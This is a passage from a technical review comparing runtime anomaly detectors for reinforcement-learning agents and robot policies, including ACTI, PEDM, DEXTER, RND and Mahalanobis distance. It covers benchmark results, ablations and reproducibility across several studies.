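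| Detector | FPR at 95% TPR | Detection delay (timesteps) | Scoring time per transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.128 | 11.1 | 1.7 |
| DEXTER | 0.206 | 46.4 | 18,439 |
| PEDM | 0.220 | 12.5 | 222 |
| Window statistics | 0.221 | 38.9 | 14 |
| Single dynamics model | 0.240 | 11.8 | 0.6 |
| Disagreement | 0.345 | 27.1 | 2.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.385 | 53.1 | 0.04 |
| CUSUM | 0.505 | 182.5 | 2.6 |
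| Density | 0.608 | 47.2 | 38 |

Even the best detector had to flag about one clean timestep in eight to catch 95% of the shifted ones. DEXTER, PEDM and window statistics flagged more than one in five, and their rates were much closer than their different designs would suggest.

The delays look worse once one compares them with guessing. A detector that fired at random on 5% of timesteps would raise its first alarm about 19 timesteps after the onset. Only ACTI, PEDM and the single dynamics model in this table were faster. The comparison is rough, since missed episodes inflate the slower averages and real false alarms come in clusters. Still, a mean delay of 40 or 50 timesteps is not evidence of a quick alarm. The three fast detectors all score prediction error in some form, and the difference between ACTI and PEDM was not significant. (PEDM's delay had been 272 timesteps in the benchmark,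 under a stricter threshold.)

ACTI scored transitions about 127 times faster than PEDM, but PEDM needed only 1.2 milliseconds per transition in its slowest environment, and a robot that acts 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each step. The difference would matter on very small hardware or in much faster control loops. DEXTER's computation time is a more serious obstacle. It took between 4 and 117 milliseconds per transition, so on Breakout it could monitor only about nine steps a second. Fitting it to 30 clean episodes took between 2 and 100 minutes, compared with 44 seconds for PEDM and about 7 for ACTI at the median.

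### The order changes on the remaining shifts

Fifteen combinations passed the severity screening but belonged to shifts that had failed in at least one environment. Mittag and colleagues reported them separately from the main ranking. These combinations are especially useful because they include most of the dynamics shifts. The table gives the matched-time AUROC of six established detectors.

| Shift | Environment | PEDM | DEXTER | Window statistics | Disagreement | Mahalanobis | Density |
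|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken correlation | LunarLander | 0.932 | 0.886 | 0.940 | 0.668 | 0.600 | 0.647 |
| Broken correlation | HalfCheetah | 0.943 | 0.785 | 0.794 | 0.835 | 0.816 | 0.705 |
| Broken correlation | Ant | 0.880 | 0.755 | 0.819 | 0.776 | 0.788 | 0.668 |
| Broken correlation | Humanoid | 0.957 | 0.757 | 0.836 | 0.807 | 0.906 | 0.531 |
| Broken correlation | Breakout | 0.881 | 0.668 | 0.787 | 0.907 | 0.898 | 0.654 |
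| Constant scaling | LunarLander | 0.790 | 0.737 | 0.723 | 0.536 | 0.545 | 0.602 |
| Constant scaling | Acrobot | 0.948 | 0.766 | 0.621 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.554 |
| Constant scaling | Breakout | 0.727 | 0.874 | 0.917 | 0.843 | 0.835 | 0.784 |
| Gradual scaling | LunarLander | 0.729 | 0.679 | 0.657 | 0.526 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| Gradual scaling | Acrobot | 0.894 | 0.707 | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.522 | 0.536 |
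| Gradual scaling | Breakout | 0.667 | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.769 | 0.721 |
| Delayed observations | LunarLander | 0.733 | 0.508 | 0.514 | 0.518 | 0.504 | 0.509 |
| Delayed observations | Breakout | 0.540 | 0.639 | 0.515 | 0.487 | 0.482 | 0.481 |
| Scaling tied to the action | Acrobot | 0.622 | 0.545 | 0.490 | 0.512 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| Scaling tied to the action | Breakout | 0.600 | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.519 | 0.419 | 0.444 |

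PEDM was the best of these six detectors in nine of the ten combinations outside Breakout. On Breakout it was best in only one of five, and it came last on both kinds of untargeted scaling. Window statistics scored highest on those two, with 0.917 and 0.847, and even Mahalanobis distance scored about 0.1 higher than PEDM.

Part of the reason may be how the researchers created the faults on Breakout. In the robot simulators they could change the physical state itself, but on Breakout they altered the observations the policy receives. Scaling those could easily produce values that never occur in normal play, which any detector of unusual states would flag. The 128 random pixel combinations may also be hard for a dynamics model to forecast. Mittag and colleagues tested only one such set, so it's unclear whether PEDM does badly on images or only on this encoding of them.

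The difference between prediction error and ensemble disagreement is clearer in LunarLander and Acrobot than it was on the four shared shifts. Under constant and gradual scaling, disagreement scored between 0.53 and 0.59, while PEDM scored between 0.73 and 0.95. As in the earlier example of the doubled gain, the models in the ensemble still made similar predictions.

CUSUM did worse than chance on broken correlation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.48 in all five environments. It adds up deviations that persist in one direction. Normal readings change slowly and often stay on one side of their average for a while. Broken correlation shuffles the readings across time, which breaks up those stretches and keeps the running total lower than in a clean run.

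ACTI or one of the two detectors closest to it came first in ten of the fifteen combinations, PEDM in two, window statistics in two and DEXTER+C in one. ACTI's largest advantage was on Breakout with scaling tied to the action, where it scored 0.894 and PEDM scored 0.600. No detector in the study did well on the same kind of fault in Acrobot, where the best score was 0.645.

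## Which parts of a detector improve its score

Every detector combines a model or statistic, a formula that turns its output into a score, and often further processing of the scores. A ranking compares whole detectors, while an ablation removes or replaces one part and repeats the test. The change in AUROC measures what that part added.

### One model or several

Three detectors in the ACTI study use forward dynamics models, and comparing them is almost an ablation. Averaged over the four shared shifts, matched-time AUROC was 0.864 for ensemble disagreement, 0.911 for the prediction error of a single deterministic model, and 0.917 for PEDM. The disagreement detector has exactly five times as many parameters as the single model, so it evidently consists of five networks of the same size. Comparing one network's forecast with the outcome therefore worked better than comparing five networks'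 forecasts with each other, and this difference accounts for 0.047 of the 0.053 gap between disagreement and PEDM.

PEDM gains the remaining 0.006 with, at the median, 17 times as many parameters as the single model, 12 times the fitting time and about 350 times the time to score a transition. Its advantage comes entirely from the three walking robots, where it led by 0.014 to 0.023. The single model was slightly ahead on LunarLander, Acrobot and Breakout.

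But the four shared shifts probably undersell PEDM, because only one of them changes the dynamics. The extra results that Mittag and colleagues reported outside the main ranking give a different picture for scaled dynamics:

| Shift | Environment | Single model | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant scaling | LunarLander | 0.686 | 0.790 |
| Constant scaling | Acrobot | 0.868 | 0.948 |
| Constant scaling | Breakout | 0.833 | 0.727 |
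| Gradual scaling | LunarLander | 0.633 | 0.729 |
| Gradual scaling | Acrobot | 0.798 | 0.894 |
| Gradual scaling | Breakout | 0.759 | 0.667 |

PEDM beat the single model in all ten of the extra combinations outside Breakout, by an average of 0.063, which is ten times its lead in the main ranking. On Breakout, it lost in four of five combinations.

It isn't clear that the ensemble caused those ten wins, because PEDM also differs from the single model in its Gaussian outputs and its nearest-sample score. The study included neither a single probabilistic model nor an ensemble of plain ones, so it can't separate the effects of these differences. The ablation by Danesh and Fern isolates the ensemble's effect better. Using five recurrent models instead of one raised their scores by 0.03 to 0.08, and by 0.02 to 0.05 for forecasts ten steps ahead. Half of their faults changed the dynamics, so their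 larger gain is consistent with the table. They also found that four samples per model did worse than eight, but 32 or 128 did no better than eight, so some of a sampling detector's computation may be avoidable.

### How ACTI turns a miss into a score

ACTI's raw score $c_t$ is a forward model's log probability for a transition minus a backward model's. ACTI computes these probabilities by fitting a Gaussian distribution to each model's prediction errors on clean data. The subtraction is meant to isolate what is abnormal about a transition, because one that is merely hard to predict should be hard in both directions, so the difficulty should cancel.

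Two processing steps follow, calibration ($z_t$) and smoothing ($S_t$):

$$z_t = \frac{|c_t - \mu_t|}{\sigma_t}, \qquad S_t = \frac{z_t + z_{t-1} + \dots + z_{t-19}}{20}.$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of $c_t$ at the same timestep of 20 clean episodes.

Calibration can help even in a matched-time comparison. In the earlier example, where a shift added 1.5 to clean scores of 4, 5 and 6, the matched AUROC was 0.89. Subtracting the usual score at each timestep leaves 0 throughout the clean run and 1.5 throughout the shifted one, which raises the AUROC to 1.

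Smoothing helps most with mild faults. If scores are Gaussian and a fault raises their mean by half a standard deviation, scoring single timesteps gives an AUROC of 0.64. Averaging 20 independent scores reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.5 and raises the AUROC to 0.94. Neighboring timesteps are correlated in practice, so the real gain is smaller. If the fault raises the mean by three standard deviations, single timesteps already give 0.98, so averaging can add little. This fits the earlier finding that ACTI's lead over PEDM was large at the lowest severity and nearly vanished at the highest.

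### What each part of ACTI added

The table gives the effect of each part on AUROC and on detection delay. A negative change in delay means a faster alarm.

| Part | Change in AUROC | Change in delay (timesteps) | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward model added to the forward one | −0.002 | +2.2 | All five |
| Action given to both models | +0.010 | −6.4 | All five |
| Calibration at each timestep instead of one for the whole episode | +0.009 | −16.4 | Middle |
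| Averaging over 20 timesteps instead of none | +0.040 | +4.0 | Middle |

The backward model gave ACTI its name but did not improve its scores. Mittag and colleagues call the version without it ACTI-Forward. The difference in AUROC was not statistically significant, but ACTI-Forward raised alarms sooner and had a significantly better AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve, which gives more weight than AUROC to the highest-scoring timesteps). A version with only the backward model also matched ACTI's AUROC. The researchers had planned the comparison with ACTI-Forward in advance, and they recommend it over ACTI, the detector they set out to test.

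They suggest that calibration already removes much of the shared difficulty that the backward model was meant to cancel, and that the two models' misses may be correlated. Bayes' rule points to a deeper problem. If both models had learned the clean data perfectly, the raw score would reduce to

$$c_t = \log P(s_{t+1} \mid a_t) - \log P(s_t \mid a_t),$$

where $P(s_{t+1} \mid a_t)$ is how common the next state is after that action in clean data, and $P(s_t \mid a_t)$ is how common the current state is when the policy chooses that action. The score would then depend only on how ordinary the two states are. In the earlier example of the doubled actuator gain, the forward log probability falls by 12.5. If the action doesn't depend on the position, the backward one falls by about 12.3, so almost all of the evidence cancels. Real models are only approximations, and their misses need not match far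 from the training data. That is presumably why ACTI still scored about 0.96 on constant scaling in Acrobot.

Another ablation also counts against the idea behind the backward model. On Breakout at the middle severity, the raw difference had an AUROC of 0.491 and its negative 0.548, while the absolute distance from the clean value had 0.922. So faults did not make transitions consistently more or less "irreversible" but moved the score away from normal in either direction. (An AUROC and that of the negated score should add up to exactly 1. These add up to 1.04, so something else must have differed slightly between the two versions.)

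Including the action gives a small but consistent gain. The pilot's estimate of this gain, 0.09, was too high. Mittag and colleagues say the gain is small because their policies were nearly deterministic, so the action was already mostly predictable from the state.

Including actions made a large difference in one case, though, which the average doesn't show. With delayed observations on LunarLander, ACTI scored about 0.68 and the version without actions scored 0.517. Delayed observations still form a consistent sequence of states, and only the actions no longer match it. Oddly, including actions made almost no difference for scaling tied to a particular action, a shift its designers intended as a direct test of action conditioning. It raised the score by 0.008 on Acrobot and lowered it by 0.003 on Breakout.

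Calibrating scores by timestep improved AUROC only slightly but made alarms much faster. This is probably because a single scale for the whole episode needs a threshold high enough for the stages where clean scores vary most, which is too high for the other stages. The method assumes that a given timestep falls at roughly the same stage of the task in every episode. That holds for a simulated task that always starts the same way, but not for a robot that works continuously.

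Smoothing had by far the largest effect on AUROC. At the middle severity, it raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the average delay from 2.2 to 6.2 timesteps. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the fallback. The extra four timesteps could matter for the robot arm described earlier, which on average had to stop 10 to 20 timesteps before a drop.

### Whether PEDM had the same processing

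ACTI's average lead over PEDM was 0.041, almost exactly the gain from smoothing. The match is partly a coincidence, because the lead is averaged over all five severities, while the smoothing gain was measured only at the middle one. But it raises the question of whether PEDM's scores were smoothed too.

Mittag and colleagues state that every variant of ACTI uses the same calibration and smoothing, but they mention neither step for PEDM, which appears not to have used them. ACTI's lead over PEDM therefore can't be credited to ACTI's model.

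The single dynamics model makes the point more strongly. It has exactly half as many parameters as ACTI's two networks together, so ACTI-Forward appears to use a network of the same size. The single model averaged 0.911, and ACTI-Forward's average works out at about 0.960. Most of that 0.049 probably comes from the processing, since the networks are so similar. (They are not quite identical in use: ACTI-Forward predicts the change in state and corrects for correlations between the misses.)

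Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, found a similarly large effect from scoring alone, though on a crane driven by human operators instead of a trained policy. They weakened a motor or disturbed the load in 160 of 240 runs. Their detector combines a world model's prediction error with an estimate of hidden properties such as motor strength, and measures how far both are from clean reference values.

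On motion-capture data, plain Euclidean distance gave an average precision (a measure closely related to AUPRC) of 0.83, compared with 0.17 for random scores. Dividing each coordinate by its normal spread raised average precision to 0.92 with the same trained models. Mahalanobis distance, which also accounts for correlations, gave 0.92 too. Replacing one type of network with another changed the result only from 0.91 to 0.93.

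PEDM's formula in OOD-RL-Bench, as Mittag and colleagues give it, adds up squared prediction errors without dividing them by their normal spread. Unless the states were rescaled beforehand, a reading with large units can dominate the score. ACTI uses log probabilities, which correct for this.

An ablation can show that a detector doesn't need one of its parts, as with ACTI's backward model, but not that the useful parts are specific to that detector. Averaging over 20 timesteps would work with almost any score, and calibration might suit PEDM particularly well because its clean scores change over an episode.

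Applying both steps to PEDM would be a simple test, but it is missing from the results. If the steps added 0.049 to PEDM's score, as they seem to do for the single model, PEDM would reach 0.966 and rank first. It might well gain less, because one large error on clean data would raise a 20-step average for 20 timesteps.

Adding up the gains in the table also can't explain ACTI's lead, because each gain measures the effect of one part with the others in place, and the parts can overlap. If calibration and the backward model both address the same difficulty, removing either alone lowers the score only slightly, and measuring their combined contribution requires removing both. Mittag and colleagues tested the backward model only with calibration switched on.

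### DEEDEE with one statistic removed

Aljaafari and colleagues also separately tested DEEDEE's two statistics, the window average and the similarity measure. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the settings in each group.

| Test | Settings | Both statistics | Window average alone | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated observation noise | 12 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Correlated state noise | 12 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
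| Older dynamics shifts, Pusher | 10 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Older dynamics shifts, Reacher | 10 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

Similarity and the window average together had the best average score in every group, but not the best score in every setting. On the older dynamics shifts, the window average alone beat the pair in four of 20 settings. One was severely scaled actions in Pusher, where it scored 0.79 and the pair scored 0.76. The other three were on Reacher, where similarity alone was close to chance and probably added mostly noise. On observation noise, similarity alone tied with the pair in seven of 12 settings, and the window average alone tied in two.

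Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that combining the two statistics gives "significantly better results", but they report no spread and no significance test. The larger gaps are fairly convincing. For example, on CartPole with light 2-step state noise, the pair scored 0.77 and similarity alone scored 0.50. Gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 could be due to chance, including the one in the Pusher setting where the window average won. On state noise, similarity alone scored exactly 0.01 below the pair in nine of 12 settings, which is strangely regular for results from different tasks and noise levels.

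The window average, a single statistic, also did surprisingly well against DEXTER's 794 features, averaging 0.74 on state noise to DEXTER's 0.70. The whole lead came from Reacher, where the window average scored higher in all six settings. DEXTER scored higher in all six on CartPole, so the extra features helped there but seem to have hurt on Reacher.

All versions of DEEDEE kept the ten-step window and the isolation forests, so these ablations don't measure how much either contributes. The ACTI study hints that the forests contribute little, since its window-statistics detector scored 0.898 on the four shared shifts without one, against 0.905 for DEXTER.

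## Evidence on exploration-bonus and embedding-distance scores

OOD-RL-Bench and its 2026 follow-up include no exploration-bonus score. They apply Mahalanobis distance to raw states or, on Breakout, to a fixed random projection of the image, but never to the policy's learned features. No published study seems to have run both RND and a dynamics model on the same injected shifts.

Some exploration bonuses have close counterparts among the scores already tested. Curiosity methods reward an agent when a forward model mispredicts the next state, or when several models' predictions differ. Used as detection scores, these bonuses would be the prediction-error and disagreement scores that Mittag and colleagues tested. Count-based bonuses reward rarely visited states, which a density estimate also flags. RND and embedding distances have no such close counterpart, and the evidence on them comes from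 Atari games, a simulated particle accelerator and robot arms.

### Distances in the policy's own features

Zhang and colleagues ran the main test of embedding distance on reinforcement learning agents. They trained policies for six Atari games with PPO, a standard training algorithm, and extracted 512 features per state from the second-to-last layer. They compressed these to 50 numbers before fitting the detectors.

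The test set was half clean states and half shifted ones, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Some shifted states had Gaussian noise on the pixels. Others had an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the image that Zhang and colleagues computed from the policy to push it towards its least likely action. The rest were frames from a different game.

All five detectors measured distances between the same features. Two used Euclidean distance, one of them after scaling each feature by its normal spread. Two used Mahalanobis distance, one with a single covariance matrix for all actions and the other with a separate matrix for each action. The fifth was a "robust" version of the per-action detector that estimated the mean and covariance from the most tightly packed part of the clean data. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over two settings in each of the six games.

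| Shift | Euclidean | Scaled Euclidean | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, one covariance per action | Robust Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | 50 | 52 | 55 | 57 | 87 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 71 | 93 | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Frames from another game | 52 | 55 | 57 | 59 | 86 |

Ordinary Mahalanobis distance had an accuracy of only 50.4% at detecting a different game, tested with the Breakout policy and frames from Asterix. On Breakout itself, the same detector reached 88.3% on adversarial perturbations of size 0.001 but only 51.6% on random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is nominally twenty times larger.

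The choice of features probably explains this. The policy's last layer computes the action directly from the features, so a perturbation that changes the action must also change the features. Random noise and foreign images need not change them. Embedding distance is therefore closer to a measure of how much an input disturbs the policy's decision than of how novel the input is.

The robust version's advantage is harder to interpret, because accuracy depends on the threshold. Zhang and colleagues chose a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean states. On the racing game Enduro, the ordinary version reached 99.4% on adversarial perturbations, which is possible only if it flagged at most 1.2% of clean states. The robust version scored exactly 95.9% in five of the six Enduro settings, which is what a detector would get by catching every shifted state and flagging 8.2% of the clean ones. The robust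 version was in effect using a looser threshold, and some of its lead of 27 to 30 points on noise and foreign frames may come from that. AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold, so it would separate this effect from any real difference in detection ability.

Even the robust version sometimes failed. With features from the Asterix policy, its accuracy on frames from Space Invaders was 46.4%, so it flagged those frames less often than Asterix's own. With the two games swapped, its accuracy was 97.4%.

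Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors while the policy was still learning and discarded the trajectories they flagged. The robust version no longer consistently did best, and scaled Euclidean distance sometimes did as well as either Mahalanobis version. The researchers suspect that the covariance estimates were too noisy while the features kept changing.

*A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the published version of this work, calls the method MDX. It adds a variant that sets its threshold by conformal prediction, without the Gaussian assumption, and extends the tests to classical control tasks and autonomous driving.

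The Atari comparison can rank ways of measuring distance, but it can't rank detector families because it included no dynamics model or RND. It also computed no distances on the images themselves, so it can't show whether the policy's features are a better input than the raw observations. All of its shifts altered images, and none changed the dynamics.

### RND as an alarm on robot policies

Most of the evidence on RND as an alarm comes from robot arms trained to imitate human demonstrations, without any reward. Researchers judge the detectors by whether they predict that the robot will fail its task.

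Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a detector called FIPER around RND. They trained RND only on successful runs and applied it to the policy's internal encoding of its observations, because they expected anomalies there to be more closely related to failure than anomalies in the raw images. FIPER sums the RND error over a short window because their policies could often cope with a brief anomaly.

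FIPER's second score measures how uncertain the policy is across many action plans sampled for the same observation. FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues added this condition because a pure novelty detector fires on any unfamiliar situation, including those the policy can handle. Across five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and faster than the existing methods they compared it with. Because this result is for both scores together, it doesn't show how good RND is alone.

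In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) presented the *FAIL-Detect* framework and compared nine scores, including RND, density estimates, a clustering method and a measure of how smoothly the robot moves. RND received the last two observations and the planned actions. Learned scores, a group that includes RND, were mostly effective, but the best score overall was the team's own logpZO. It trains a flow model, a network that gradually transforms observations into Gaussian noise, and flags an observation if the resulting noise vector is unusually long.

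Both papers cite earlier work in which RND beat deep ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Xu and colleagues add that methods of this kind can be sensitive to network design. Even if RND generally beats deep ensembles, that doesn't place it above PEDM. Deep ensembles usually score novelty by disagreement, and PEDM also beat disagreement on average in the 2026 follow-up.

### Three scores on the same features

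*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of RND and embedding distance. The researchers monitored two vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models were X-VLA, with 0.9 billion parameters, and $\pi_{0.5}$, with 3.6 billion. Each controlled a real robot on six tasks, for roughly 80 attempts per task.

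These models generate a sequence of actions at a time, starting from random noise. The noise affects the features that feed into the last layer, so the same observation can produce different features. Seligmann and colleagues removed this variation by using the same noise sample every time they extracted features. They then computed a Mahalanobis distance for each position in the action sequence, with a separate mean and covariance for each position, and used the largest distance as the embedding score.

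They then gave the same features to RND and logpZO, using the settings that Römer and colleagues and Xu and colleagues had published. The table gives the AUPRC, where higher is better, and a penalized detection time, where lower is better. The detection time is the point in the episode when the first alarm comes, or the end of the episode if the detector misses the failure. It is combined over all useful thresholds.

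| Task | Policy | AUPRC: RND | AUPRC: logpZO | AUPRC: Mahalanobis | Time: RND | Time: logpZO | Time: Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Blocks | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Drawer | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
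| Kitchen | X-VLA | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Kitchen | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Stack T | X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Stack T | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Mixer | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Cups | X-VLA | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
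| Cups | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Average | X-VLA | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average | $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, because both measures depend on how often the robot failed. A detector that guesses at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of attempts that failed. X-VLA failed in about three quarters of its attempts on Stack T, so guessing would score about 0.75 there, which makes 0.97 less impressive than it looks.

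RND and Mahalanobis distance are practically tied. RND had the higher AUPRC in five rows, Mahalanobis distance in four, and they were equal in three. LogpZO was the least consistent, with clear wins on Cups and clear losses on Mixer with $\pi_{0.5}$ and on Stack T with X-VLA. Most results for RND and logpZO come from a single seed. On Kitchen, where the researchers ran three seeds, the 95% interval with $\pi_{0.5}$ was 0.41 to 0.88 for RND and 0.41 to 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance. Both intervals are far wider than any gap between the averages.

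Seligmann and colleagues recommend Mahalanobis distance as the default, mainly because it is simpler and needs no training. Preparing it took 70 minutes, compared with 153 for RND and 183 for logpZO. These are sensible reasons, but they don't show that embedding distance detects more.

The choice of features mattered much more than the choice of score. Without the fixed noise sample, RND's average AUPRC on $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 0.73 to 0.49. Using one mean and covariance for the whole planned sequence lowered the AUPRC of Mahalanobis distance on X-VLA from 0.91 to about 0.74. Switching between the three scores never changed an average AUPRC by more than 0.04.

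Seligmann and colleagues also tested the Mahalanobis alarm on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that perturbs familiar robot tasks. As on Atari, the alarm's performance also depended on the policy. It detected every failure of X-VLA in all four groups of tasks, but only 20% to 44% of the failures of $\pi_{0.5}$.

The study also contains what may be the only published results for RND, embedding distance and a learned predictor on the same robot tasks. The predictor, RAPT, forecasts the arm's next position and gripper state from its past states and actions. Its average AUPRC was 0.85 with X-VLA and 0.71 with $\pi_{0.5}$, somewhat below both RND and Mahalanobis distance. RAPT's lower average with X-VLA comes from the Kitchen task, where it scored 0.52 and the other two scored 1.00.

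This is weak evidence against prediction-error detectors in general. RAPT was built for walking robots and receives no images, so it cannot detect something unfamiliar in the camera view if the arm still moves normally. RND and Mahalanobis distance use features from a network that does receive images.

### Why failure labels are only indirect evidence

In an injected-shift test, an alarm is correct if it comes after the shift begins, whereas in the robot studies it is correct if it comes during an attempt that ends in failure. These criteria can conflict. Xu and colleagues trained a robot to wipe up spills with white and gray towels, then tested it with a green one, and it sometimes succeeded. An alarm about the green towel during a successful attempt would correctly detect novelty but would be scored as false under the failure criterion.

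The opposite conflict occurs when a policy fails in a familiar situation, for example by letting an object slip. A novelty detector correctly does not flag the situation, but it is scored as having missed the failure.

Another score from Seligmann and colleagues, action chunk consistency, predicts failure without measuring novelty. It compares each new action plan with the part of the previous plan that the robot has not yet executed, and it makes no comparison with the training data. Its AUPRC averaged about 0.94 on X-VLA and 0.83 on $\pi_{0.5}$, better than any of the three scores in the table. A robot whose plans keep changing is likely to fail, whether or not the scene is new. The full VLA-FAIL detector raises an alarm when either this score or the Mahalanobis distance is too high, whereas FIPER raises one only when both of its scores are too high.

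Episode length may also distort the results if failed attempts last longer than successful ones, as they did for Li and colleagues. A detector that fires at random on 1% of timesteps would raise an alarm in 63% of episodes with 100 timesteps and in 87% of those with 200. Episode length probably affects all the scores in a comparison, so it should distort their ranking less than their absolute values.

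Imitation training is another difference, though probably a smaller one. RND and Mahalanobis distance need only a network's features and some clean data, so they can run on policies trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning. But the features depend on the training, and the results from Atari and the two robot models suggest a detector that works on one network may fail on another. We therefore can't assume that any of these rankings hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning.

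### Do these scores miss a dynamics shift?

In the earlier example of an actuator with doubled gain, RND and embedding distance stayed low until the policy drove the agent somewhere unfamiliar. The Atari and real-robot comparisons don't test this prediction, because neither included an injected change in dynamics.

In the closest test, Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, used reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets the strengths of 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator beamline. They then moved one magnet by up to a meter, which changes how the beam responds to the controller's settings. Their detector never received the magnet's position. It compressed each beam profile, a record of the beam's width and slope along the whole line, into three numbers and computed a Mahalanobis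 distance from them. A separate autoencoder did the compression, so the score is an embedding distance but doesn't use the policy's features.

The distance rose gradually as the magnet moved. It was roughly 2 to 4 for profiles near the center of the clean data and about 5 to 6 for those with the magnet far out of place. This fits the prediction, since the score responded to the altered beam and became large only once the beam looked unlike the clean data. The case favors a state-based detector because each observation covers the whole beamline, so a single observation shows the bend caused by a misplaced magnet.

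The separation may also be too small for a reliable alarm. Saxena and Scheinker define their score as a squared distance and model the clean data as a standard Gaussian in three dimensions. If the reported values are squared distances, between 11% and 17% of clean profiles would exceed the values at the largest displacements, and an alarm threshold at the 95% level (7.8) would never be crossed. If they are unsquared distances, the separation is much better, but the clean values are surprisingly high for such a Gaussian. Saxena and Scheinker report no false-alarm rate that would settle this, and they tested no other detector.

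Two other results are consistent with this. When Mittag and colleagues scaled the dynamics of LunarLander and Acrobot, Mahalanobis distance on raw states detected the change at close to chance level. On the robots, Seligmann and colleagues describe failures that their embedding distance missed because the policy's features stayed close to the training data, even though its successive action plans contradicted each other. The robot failures were not known to be dynamics shifts, but the distance scores have the same weakness in both cases.

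However, the prediction holds only for scores computed from one state at a time. Xu and colleagues used a version of RND that takes two consecutive observations as input, and a pair can be unfamiliar even if both observations are ordinary. In the earlier example, the gentle policy commands $a = -x$. From position 2, the clean agent moves to about 1, and the agent with the doubled gain moves to about 0. Position 0 is completely ordinary, so RND on single states would not detect the fault. But the clean data contain practically no steps from 2 to 0, so RND trained on pairs could in principle flag the fault immediately, without a dynamics model.

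Whether it would do so in practice depends on how strongly RND's error responds to an unusual combination of familiar values. The robot studies don't show this, because they didn't inject actuator faults or compare RND on pairs with RND on single observations.

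## How far the rankings reproduce across studies, thresholds and seeds

Four papers compare PEDM with DEXTER, more than compare any other pair of detectors, so this pair gives the best evidence on whether a ranking holds when another team repeats the test.

### Copied scores and new ones

Aljaafari and colleagues state that they used the implementations from Nasvytis and colleagues, but they almost certainly reused the results as well. Both papers report AUROCs for the same 116 combinations of setting and detector: 24 correlated-noise settings with four detectors each, and ten older dynamics shifts on Reacher with PEDM and DEXTER. Of these 116 pairs of AUROCs, 114 agree to the second decimal. Fresh runs wouldn't agree so closely, because the onsets, starting states and fitted models all involve chance. If each AUROC varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.01, about a quarter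 of the pairs would match. For these settings, the two papers therefore contain only one experiment on PEDM, DEXTER and the changepoint detectors.

The two scores that differ are DEXTER's on changed body mass in Reacher. Nasvytis and colleagues report 0.71 for the minor version and 0.73 for the severe one, but the DEEDEE paper lists 0.85 and 0.88. This looks like a copying error, because the DEEDEE paper lists the same two values for this fault on Pusher. Its text also mentions a third value, 0.76, which appears in neither pair. The higher values favor DEXTER over DEEDEE, which scored 0.72 on both versions. With the original numbers, DEXTER's average lead over DEEDEE on the 20 older shifts would fall from 0.028 to 0.014.

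The ten settings on Pusher are new, and DEXTER beat PEDM in all of them, by 0.84 to 0.74 on average. These include the severe shifts, where PEDM had won nine times out of ten on CartPole and Reacher. But PEDM's scores on Pusher are hard to believe because they barely vary with the type or size of the fault. It scored exactly 0.80 in seven of the ten settings and 0.50 on both versions of scaled actions, a fault on which it had reached 0.95 on Reacher. The scores probably reflect something else in the setup.

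PEDM's original results reproduce better for severe faults than for minor ones. Haider and colleagues designed PEDM to detect "severe perturbations" of the environment. When Nasvytis and colleagues reran it on the same kinds of shift, it scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in nine of ten severe settings and 0.56 in the tenth, changed body mass on Reacher. On the minor versions it scored between 0.59 and 0.82. The rerun supports the claim that PEDM detects severe changes, but it doesn't test the original ranking because it left out RIQN, PEDM's main rival at the time. None of the later comparisons included both detectors.

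### PEDM against DEXTER, study by study

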